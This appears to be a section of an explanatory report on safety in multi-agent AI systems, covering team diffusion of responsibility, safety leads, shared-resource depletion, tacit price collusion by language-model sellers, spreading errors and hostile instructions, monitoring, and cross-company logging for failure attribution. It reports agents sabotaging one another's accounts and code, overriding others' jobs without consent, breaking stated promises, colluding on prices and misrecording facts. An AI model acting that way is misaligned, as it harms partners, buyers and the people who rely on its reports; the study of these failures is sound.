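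A small gap between a team and a single agent doesn't prove the team is safe either. Sonnet 4.6's team caught 19 percentage points more sepsis cases with the best of the measures described below, so the ordinary team can have caught at most 81%. The single agent scored only one point higher than the ordinary team, and both fell well short of the 95% target.

### Diffusion of responsibility

In what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, people in a group do less to prevent harm than they would alone because each leaves it to the others. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the agents' behavior, which is separate from formal measures of blame. On the sepsis task, the pattern can occur at two stages.

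A coding agent responsible for one part may never run the complete classifier on real patient data, so it doesn't see that the classifier is missing sepsis cases. Even an agent that does see the problem may say that another agent should fix it, argue that it needs no fixing, or ignore it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete system, discovered harm and tried to fix it. It had to support each finding with a quotation. In ordinary teams, some agent discovered harm in an average of 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of news runs. No ordinary team running Mythos Preview discovered harm in the news task.

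Trying to fix the harm made the largest difference. With the model and type of team held constant, sepsis runs in which agents tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it scored about 28 points higher than runs in which they did none of these. Runs in which agents tested and found harm but did not try to fix it scored about 8 points lower than runs without any testing, perhaps because agents are more likely to notice harm when there is more of it.

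A mediation analysis estimates how much of single agents' safety advantage is explained by their checking and repairing more. In the sepsis task, most of the advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for these behaviours, as expected if they make single agents safer. The table shows average gains over the ordinary team, in percentage points. The last two rows include a written safety specification, which sets out what the complete system must do to be safe.

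| Set-up | Gain in safety score | Gain left after allowing for testing, discovery and fixing | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 | 76% |
| Team with a safety specification | 15 | 14 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 12 | 62% |

This is good evidence but not proof. The experimenters assigned the set-ups at random, so the set-ups caused the total gains. But they did not control which agents tested or fixed anything, so something else, such as a more cautious plan at the start, could have led to both more testing and a better score. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and even that could be due to chance.

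### Why a lead and a written specification worked best

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, in charge of the safety of the complete system and allowed to change any coder's files. The manager wrote a specification of the safety requirements before dividing up the work and gave it to every coder.

Adding a lead alone raised sepsis scores by 79 points with Mythos Preview, 38 with Opus 4.6 and 16 with Sonnet 4.6. It closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.7 and did nothing for Opus 4.1. Only the combination of a lead and a specification reliably brought teams into the range of single-agent scores, and it also worked in the worst runs. With Mythos Preview, the combination raised the average by 84 points, so the ordinary team had been catching at most 16% of sepsis cases.

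The lead made the team more likely to test the whole system and fix the problems it found. The specification did not lead the team to test more or find more problems. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the work.

The combination was also the most reliable choice in the news task, although with Opus 4.6 the team scored 8 points below the single agent. In the consulting tasks, the lead was an ethics adviser outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, a team with this adviser scored higher for ethics than a single agent, and adding a specification raised the score further.

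Peer review did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Each review covered one coder's work, and a part can do what its author intended while the complete classifier still misses patients. Group chat raised the sepsis score by 54 points with Mythos Preview but slightly lowered it with Opus 4.6.

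Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap either. Requiring them to report concerns to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them, also failed to close it. The lead, by contrast, had both a clear duty to look for problems and the power to fix them.

A leader without a specific duty may achieve little. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that built a fantasy game together. Making one agent the chief executive hardly changed the results, and the games were consistently bad.

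A high safety score in the sepsis task may reflect more caution rather than better diagnosis, because a classifier that treats everyone catches every case, at $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as their standard because it sees the whole problem, but a hospital might reasonably choose a different balance between safety and cost. The hospital should state in the specification which target comes first, so that the coders don't each decide for themselves.

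### Teams with other models and more than one principal

Srinivasan and colleagues' teams all ran copies of one developer's model and worked towards a shared goal. A mixed team does neither, and models from different developers can respond very differently to the same team.

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave three models problems along with a wrong answer attributed to simulated AI reviewers. With two reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never conformed to the group. Reviewers from a model's own family lowered its accuracy more than a mixed group did. This is a reason to run the safety lead on a different developer's model from the rest of the team, though the reviewers in the experiment were not real agents. A remedy that works for one developer's model may also not work for another's.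 Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, found that an accountability measure made one developer's model safer and another's less safe.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the closest evidence on agents with different principals. In one experiment, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of computing jobs to run overnight. All the jobs drew on one budget, which was too small to run them all. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible result. Teams running Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, compared with 64% for a single agent serving all the researchers.

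As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead that had no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change the jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version beat the team without a lead. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 also beat the single agent that served everyone.

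A shared list of priorities can partly replace a lead. In a second experiment, four agents competed to get software fixes approved before a deadline. Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one.

These results suggest that a lead can help agents that serve different people. However, the experiments measured useful work rather than safety, and every agent in a team ran the same model. The experimenters also created the lead themselves, so no principal had to agree to it.

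### Agents that exceed their remit

Letting every agent fix whatever looks unsafe can be risky. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that takes the initiative without permission can also cause harm.

Anthropic tested agents that had conflicting instructions and could undo each other's work. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

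With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although some agents had first locked the others out. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all. A truce may come too late if an agent has already shut down a partner's system.

Agents that overstep can also appear to perform better. In the computing-budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A company that judges agents only by the team's total output could therefore end up favouring those that override their partners.

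Making agents more obedient to the group risks making them go along with its misconduct. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a tension between this risk and that of agents so attached to their own task that they take extreme action. Clear limits on who may intervene, and how, reduce the need to rely on each agent's judgement.

### A safety lead for several companies

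In the sepsis experiment, the lead could read and change everything because one organisation ran the whole team. Separate companies would have to agree to give a lead each of these powers.

| What the lead needs | In the sepsis experiment | For the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the whole | A shared workspace | The packaged weight from the supplier and the load limit from the carrier |
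| A way to check the whole | Running the complete classifier on patient records | Comparing the total load with the limit before departure |
| Power to act | Changing any file | Holding the truck until the carrier fixes the problem |
| A standard to apply | The manager's specification | A specification that all three companies have signed |

The lead doesn't need to see prices or the agents' private instructions. It also shouldn't be able to rewrite a partner's agent, since few companies would accept that. A simple division of authority would allow any agent to report a danger, the lead to pause the affected handoff, and only an agent's owner to change it.

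This gives the lead less power than it had in the sepsis experiment, and nobody has tested whether it is enough. The results with advisory leads in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment are encouraging. But reporting to the manager failed, which suggests that the lead should run its own checks rather than wait for other agents to raise concerns.

The packaged weight should be a required field for the supplier to fill in, because a discussion between agents may not reveal it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. Single agents given all the facts were almost always right.

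The specification should be equally concrete. A rule like "Loads must be safe" leaves each agent to decide what counts as safe. A better rule would say that no truck may leave with more than its rated load, including packaging, that the carrier must weigh each truck, and that the lead may hold a truck if its weight is missing or too high. Each agent should also keep its own safety duties, because otherwise the others may assume that safety is the lead's job and stop checking.

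The power to pause also needs limits. A lead run by the retailer could hold the carrier's truck to gain an advantage in a price dispute. The companies could share the cost of having a neutral operator run the lead. They could also require the lead to give a written reason for each pause, and a named person at the carrier to decide within an hour whether the danger is real.

Even a neutral lead depends on honest information. In the experiments with safety leads, no agent gained by hiding a problem, but a supplier running late might understate the weight to avoid paying for a second truck. The carrier should therefore weigh the loaded truck rather than rely on the supplier's figure.

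In the open tier, nobody can appoint a lead for everyone. The retailer can still make one of its own agents or employees responsible for checking each order as a whole. It can also refuse any handoff that lacks the information needed for that check.

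## Detecting and limiting harmful collective behaviour

Checking each order as a whole still misses harm that arises only from many orders together. Suppose the agents of 50 retailers use one carrier's booking system, which can answer 1,000 requests a minute. Each agent sends 30 requests a minute to find the best truck. Together they send 1,500, so the system answers only two-thirds of them. No agent has broken a rule, and each retailer sees only that its own bookings are slow.

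Large groups of agents can also keep prices high without agreeing to, react to the same news at once, or pass on one another's errors.

### Using up a shared resource

Suppose one retailer limits its agent to 20 requests a minute. Total requests fall to 1,490 a minute, and the system answers 67% of them. Every agent used to get 20 answers a minute. Now the limited agent gets about 13 and each of the others gets 20.1. The retailer bears nearly all the loss, and the benefit is spread too thinly for anyone to notice.

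Real services have already failed in this way. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which crawlers collecting training data for language models overloaded small code-hosting websites and took some down.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of whether language-model agents can avoid depleting a shared resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit.

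The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each takes 12, the 40 tons left grow back to only 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. Each agent has then caught 32 tons, when it could have caught 120 over a year by taking 10 a month.

GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, sustained the shared resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. That rate fell to 33.3% when a greedy newcomer joined the group. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%, and the resource lasted longer when agents had to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

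Newer models can fail too. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model draw electricity from a shared reserve, and repeated this with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew by at least 11 kWh per round, the amount the four agents together needed. When it could renew by at most 9.17 kWh per round, the agents requested 21% more than that on average in the first half of the run. The reserve then averaged 39% to 58% below the level at which it renews fastest.

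The agents could have avoided this by cutting flexible demand or contributing more of their own electricity. A calculation showed that even purely selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. But the agents could not communicate or see one another's use, which made restraint harder.

Some models show restraint whether or not the situation calls for it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which a group must pay to prevent a possible catastrophe. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid an exact equal share almost every time, even when the chance of catastrophe was zero. Grok 4.20 almost never did, even when catastrophe was certain if the group paid too little.

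Restraint may also disappear as users copy one another. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model, told it to act either selfishly or for the group, and tended to copy others who earned more. When groups of four shared a resource, 56% of users ended up with the cooperative instruction, and welfare reached 91% on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%). In groups of 64, only 19% did, and welfare fell to 15%. These results suggest that a norm that works among a few partners may fail in a large market, but they are not forecasts, because the simulated agents had only two possible actions and could not talk.

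A quota limits each agent to a fixed share, such as 20 requests a minute for each of the 50 retailers. The carrier has to count the requests itself, because agents may break their promises. In a fishing game described in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing and then caught five fish.

Agents can also set binding quotas themselves. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let eight models propose and vote on rules in a version of the GovSim fishing simulation where agents that catch too little must drop out. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75% with voting, although this could be due to chance. When the lake could not feed everyone, voting saved only one run in 40. Giving the group a reserve at the start saved 11, so a quota may need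 to be combined with a reserve.

A quota wastes capacity if one retailer needs only five requests while another urgently needs 40. The carrier could instead charge for each request and raise the charge until agents send no more than 1,000 a minute. Even a selfish owner would then have a reason to avoid unnecessary requests. Registering ten agents could help a retailer evade a quota, but not the charge. However, charging favours richer retailers, and the carrier earns more when its system is congested.

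### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the others to punish a price cut, which economists call tacit collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulates a market where four sellers each earn 0.08 per round at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts the other three earns 0.34 until they respond. If all four then return to the competitive price, it has gained 0.14 once but earns 0.12 less in every later round. Pricing software makes undercutting even less attractive because rivals notice it and respond sooner.

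The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

In a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, report that adoption raised a station's margin by roughly 15%. Where every station in a small market adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than where none did. An earlier working paper by Assad put the increases at 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. These percentages apply to the margin, not the price, so a 40% increase for a station earning 10 cents a litre would add 4 cents at the pump.

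The researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. Because stations may adopt the software for reasons that themselves affect margins, the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the software's effect. Where all stations adopted it, they became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. This is consistent with tacit collusion, although the researchers found no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company.

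Lee tested sellers run by the cheapest language model from each of four developers, with as little reasoning as possible. The sellers could not communicate, and their instructions mentioned only long-run profit. The table shows averages over the last 50 of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. On the collusion index, 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

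| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers' score was negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers, not because they competed. The high prices hurt both buyers and sellers.

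Mixing models from different developers did not reliably prevent high prices, and the mixed markets taken together were not significantly less collusive than those with one model. Gemini always opened with the highest price, which tended to keep market prices high. DeepSeek and Claude priced slightly below it and earned more, so the seller that raises prices may not be the one that profits most.

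*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some differences between sellers reduce collusion. Two patient sellers priced 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one of them cared only about short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. With five patient sellers, it was 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

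How a company sets up its pricing agent also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could sustain high prices when they saw rivals' past prices and set a new price every round. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. An auditor therefore needs to examine what data an agent receives and how often it acts, as well as its model and instructions.

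Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared such instructions with outside enforcement in markets with two sellers. According to Lee, enforcement reduced collusion but the instruction did not. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it, and look for rules that punish price cuts.

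High prices can have causes other than collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that simple pricing rules can raise prices even when sellers compete. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) finds that companies may end up with correlated pricing models because they share training data. A high price is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove collusion.

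### Pricing loops and sudden switches

Two pricing rules can also interact to drive prices out of control. Suppose seller A slightly undercuts seller B by charging 0.998 times B's price. B relies on its better reputation and charges 1.27 times A's price. B starts at €100.

| Round | A's price | B's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €99.80 | €126.75 |
| 2 | €126.49 | €160.65 |
| 3 | €160.32 | €203.61 |
| 10 | €842.44 | €1,069.90 |

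Each round multiplies both prices by 0.998 × 1.27 = 1.267, so they grow by about 27%. Prices rise without limit if the product of the two factors is more than 1, and shrink towards zero if it is less than 1.

In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing rules drove up the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), one seller set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other responded by setting its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. The higher price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, the cheaper seller cut its price to $106.23, and the other's rule brought its price down to $134.97.

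The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the book when it cost over $1 million, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). The price would have taken about 13 days to rise from $1 million to its peak at one round a day, but only about 13 minutes at one round a minute, which leaves little time for a person to step in. Either seller alone could have stopped the loop by setting a maximum price.

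Language models can behave similarly. The GPT sellers in Lee's experiment mostly planned to stay close to their rivals, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last. They did not calculate profits in their written plans.

Many agents can also cause trouble by making the same sensible choice at the same moment. Suppose two chair suppliers each serve 50 retailers and can each fill 60 orders a day. One raises its price by €1 a chair. Every retailer's purchasing agent has instructions to buy from the cheaper supplier, so all 100 orders go to the other one, which can fill only 60. If that supplier then raises its own price, all the agents may switch back, and the first supplier will have the same problem.

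If each agent instead had a 10% chance of switching each day, about five would switch on the first day, and the cheaper supplier would have time to adjust. The delays have to be random, because agents that all wait exactly one hour will still switch together. But a retailer pays €400 more for each order of 400 chairs while its agent waits, so it has a reason to remove its own agent's delay and rely on the other retailers to keep theirs.

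The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a precedent from financial markets. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

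The contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover. Economists still dispute how much of the crash this one sale caused. The programs were also much simpler than language-model agents, so the case shows that such a loop is possible but not how likely it is among purchasing agents.

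### Errors and instructions that spread

An error can spread when agents rely on one another's records. For example, other agents might copy the supplier's figure of 6 kg per chair, which leaves out the packaging, and their partners might copy it in turn. A carrier may then get the same answer from five agents and take this as confirmation, although all five answers come from one mistake.

How far the error spreads depends on how many others each affected agent passes it to. If every agent deals with 20 partners and one in ten of them repeats the error, each affected agent passes it to two more. The number of newly affected agents doubles at each step, reaching 1,024 at the tenth. If better checks cut the share of partners who repeat it to one in 25, each affected agent passes it to 0.8 others on average, and the error dies out after reaching about five agents.

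Attackers can use the same route to spread instructions. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent shared a link to rules that an outsider could edit, without being asked. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, one post can reach agents with many different owners. Counting the posts that contain hostile instructions measures how often people try this, but finding out how many agents obey requires records of what those agents did next.

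Deployers can reduce the spread by having agents record where each fact came from and check important ones at the source, for instance by weighing a packed chair. They can also stop their agents from treating a partner's message as an instruction. A platform can hold back messages that suddenly appear in many identical copies, but this could delay a genuine safety warning.

### Simulation and field evidence

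Only the petrol study measures one of these effects across a real market, and it concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues say that companies started using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. The Amazon book, the overloaded websites and the Flash Crash were real events, but people noticed them because they were extreme, so they provide little evidence of how often milder cases occur.

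Simulations make it easier to identify causes. Lee could change the sellers' models while keeping the rest of the market the same, which researchers can't do with petrol stations. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available in Lee's market, while the four sellers in one of Keppo and colleagues' tests priced only 11% above the competitive level. Real markets also differ because managers can override an agent and high profits may attract new sellers.

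The two kinds of evidence also differ on how prices stay high. The petrol stations quickly responded to price cuts. In Lee's experiment, Claude and Gemini mostly stopped responding to them after the first 30 rounds, and cut their own price only about one time in five. A test that looks only for punishment of price cuts, as Clark and Ershov propose, could therefore miss language-model sellers that leave prices high.

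This evidence justifies precautions that impose little burden, such as maximum prices and request limits. More burdensome measures should depend on data from real markets, because regulators cannot tell from this evidence how much language-model agents are raising prices now.

### Monitoring, limits and circuit breakers

Most of these problems can be detected only by someone who can see the whole group of agents. In the singular tier, the company that runs the agents can do this. In the federated tier, the platform or an operator that the companies appoint could do it. In the open tier, nobody sees the whole group, although a regulator may be able to demand data from individual companies.

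| Control | Who can operate it | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of all agents | A platform, appointed operator or regulator | Companies must share trading data | Harm that its measures don't capture |
| Random delays | Each deployer, or a platform for everyone | Agents react more slowly to real changes | Slow depletion and stable high prices |
| Rate limits | The owner of a resource, or a platform | Some urgent requests have to wait | Companies that register extra agents |
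| Circuit breakers | A platform or exchange | Useful trade also stops | Harm that builds up gradually |

The monitor should compare total demand with capacity, prices with costs, and the number of agents that change supplier at the same time with the usual number. It should use several measures together, because profits alone would have made the overpriced GPT market in Lee's experiment look competitive. It should also track changes in cost, because prices may all rise together only because timber has become more expensive.

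Publishing the data can make collusion easier. Germany's public record of petrol prices made the study possible, but it also lets pricing software track every competitor's price changes. Companies could instead report to the monitor in confidence, or the monitor could publish prices after a delay. Drivers would then find it harder to compare stations, so the reduction in collusion has to be worth this loss.

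A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity when a measure crosses a set limit. The limit must match how fast the problem develops. A rule that pauses any listing whose price rises by more than 50% in a day would not have caught the Amazon book, which rose by about 27% a day. The same limit applied over a week would have caught it, because at that rate the price rises more than fivefold in a week. No limit on sudden changes would catch the sellers in Lee's experiment that settled on a high price and stayed there.

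Stopping agents can also move the problem elsewhere. If a platform pauses one supplier, the purchasing agents may all turn to another and overload it. When the pause ends, they may all return at once. The platform should therefore let them return in small groups, and let orders already on the road continue.

A seller that voluntarily slows its agent's price updates may lose business to faster competitors. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* found in online retail data that sellers that updated prices daily charged 10% more for the same products than the fastest seller, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more. The fastest sellers could react to a slower seller's price, and the slower seller could not respond until its next update. A platform can avoid this disadvantage by setting the same update times for everyone, although sellers may leave for a platform without the rule.

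In the open tier, the retailer can still set a maximum price for its own agent, and the carrier can limit requests to its own booking system. Both measures protect the company that adopts them, so they are likely to last. Measures that mainly protect others, such as waiting before switching supplier, need a platform or regulator that can apply them to everyone.

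## Tracing a joint failure to its causes

When a precaution fails, the companies have to find out why. Three things contributed to the truck leaving 300 kg overweight: a weight from the supplier's agent, a booking by the carrier's agent, and a load that nobody weighed. Attribution means establishing which agents contributed to an outcome and which principals they acted for.

Reid and colleagues describe three ways attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, or it may be too tangled to show which step mattered. There may also be no decisive step, because many reasonable actions caused the harm together, as when 50 retailers' agents overloaded the booking system. Better records help in the first two cases, but a harm with no decisive step is attributable to the whole group of agents.

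### What each handoff should record

The two agents that misread "deadline" would each have a log that looks normal. The problem shows up only when someone compares what one agent sent with what the other did about it. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that regulators should require four facts at every handoff: which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced, and which developer built it. Reid and colleagues would add intermediate outputs, changes of state and the relevant context. For the truck that came too early, the carrier's entry might look like this:

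| Field | Example | What investigators learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Routing agent, version 4.2, copy 17 | Which running copy acted |
| Principal and developer | The carrier, and the company that built the agent | Who stands behind it |
| Authority | May book trucks for up to €900 | Whether it stayed within its limits |
| Input | "deadline: 2026-05-06", from the sales agent | What it had to go on |
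| Output | Truck booked for Monday 4 May | What it did |
| Link | Order number, and the number of the message it answers | Where the entry belongs in the chain |

A common logging format is emerging. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. In this kind of tracing, every request includes a number for the whole job and a number for the step that triggered it, and each system copies both into its log. Investigators can then find the whole chain of requests by searching for the job number, provided every company passed it on.

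Agents' written reasoning is worth keeping too, but Reid and colleagues warn that it may not match the strategy a model follows. Messages, tool calls and physical measurements are more reliable evidence.

### Tying an agent to its principal

An investigator who knows that copy 17 booked the truck also needs to know whom it was working for. According to Reid and colleagues, companies lose track of this when several principals share one account, when an agent serves many users and the log omits whose task it was doing, or when the identity system doesn't connect the agent to a named owner. A freight broker whose agent works for 30 small carriers could easily fail to log which carrier each task was for. Mature standards can already fix these problems inside one company.

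Between companies, each side needs an identity that the other can check. Typically, the agent holds a secret cryptographic key, and an issuer both sides trust certifies that the key belongs to one of the carrier's agents. The agent signs its messages with the key, and anyone can verify the signature.

A platform can act as the issuer in the federated tier. The open tier has no widely trusted issuer, so an agent that cheats can come back under a new name. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Cancelling an identity is also hard when nobody knows who relies on it. Certificates that expire quickly reduce this problem but work poorly for long-running agents.

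In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It lists open questions, including which details an agent's identity must contain, whether the identity should last or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. On 17 February NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, as reported in National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative also covers security and the ability of different agents to work together.

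The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on 10 November about that feedback and NIST's next steps. Companies connecting their agents now can't wait for the outcome, so they have to agree on an identity scheme themselves.

### Joining logs that different companies hold

The chain usually breaks at the company boundary, because neither company can read the other's log. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving the logs where they are and making them joinable, through shared identities, protection against tampering, and a signature from each company on its own agents' records. For one message, this could work as follows:

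1. The sales agent sends the message and calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
2. The routing agent calculates the hash of what it received and returns it in a signed receipt.
3. Each company stores the message and the receipt, together with the hash of its own previous entry. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link.
4. From time to time, each company deposits its latest hash with the platform, so that it can't quietly rewrite the whole log.

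If the carrier later claims that the message said 7 May, its copy won't match the hash it signed. But a signature doesn't make a statement true. The supplier can sign "6 kg per chair" and still be wrong. A company can also leave out an action that no partner saw.

Records that agents keep separately diverge in practice. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents served different principals and kept private files. In one security task, an agent named the right machine in its text but entered a decoy in the field that counted. Other agents reported documents as "not provided" without ever contacting the partner that held them. Some final records could no longer be traced to the instruction that authorised the action.

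No agent in any of the runs went back to a source on its own initiative to check a partner's factual claim. The agents that succeeded in joint filings had first compared their terms line by line. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated tagging and tested each model in software that suited it, so their study is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

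### Keeping secrets out of the shared record

A full log can expose price limits, customer data and the instructions that a company has spent months refining. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, agents added to this risk by pasting whole files into messages when a single fact would have been enough, and buying agents routinely disclosed their private spending policies to sellers. A log that copies every message keeps the leaked information for as long as the log exists.

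Companies can exchange only the hashes and keep the contents private until there is a dispute. However, outsiders can guess short values. If the supplier shares the hash of its lowest price, the retailer can calculate the hashes of €30, €31 and so on until one matches. The supplier can prevent this by appending a long random number to the price before hashing it, and revealing that number only to the investigator. This arrangement also makes personal data easier to delete, since a company can erase an entry's contents and leave the hash in place.

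Reid and colleagues also recommend letting agents work with placeholders, such as a code for a customer's name, while separate software fills in the real values. Logs of the agents' work then contain mostly codes.

After a failure, a neutral investigator could open only the entries for the affected order, but the cause may lie elsewhere, such as in another customer's order that was assigned the same truck. The companies should therefore agree beforehand on when the investigator may look further. Without such a rule, each company will find confidentiality reasons to withhold entries that reflect badly on it.

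### Naming the kind of failure

Once investigators have the records, they need a vocabulary for describing failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely analysed 150 logs to develop one with 14 kinds of failure in three groups. They then used it to label more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks for building agent teams. The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and are based on just over 200 logs.

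| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An agent ignores its role or repeats finished work | 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information or fails to ask for it | 37% |
| Verification | The team stops too early or checks its result badly | 21% |

The taxonomy is useful for spotting patterns, but labeling a failure doesn't establish its cause. Cemri and colleagues found that verification failures often appear even in runs that succeed. Their agents also worked together in a single system. Shekkizhar and colleagues' list of 20 failures is a better starting point for agents from separate companies, because it includes misrepresentation, leaks and actions on expired authority.

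### Finding the step that went wrong

Reading logs by hand is slow. Three experts took 84 hours to annotate 184 failures from 127 agent teams for the Who&When benchmark (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*). For each failure, they looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion.

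Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It identified the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when given the whole log at once. It identified the exact step most often when given one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, its accuracy in identifying the step fell to almost zero.

Later tools follow information through the log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model map which earlier results each step used, mark suspicious steps, and trace where each error came from and where it spread. In one example, a web agent fetched a correct table of films at step 12, an assistant overlooked one film at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The tool correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

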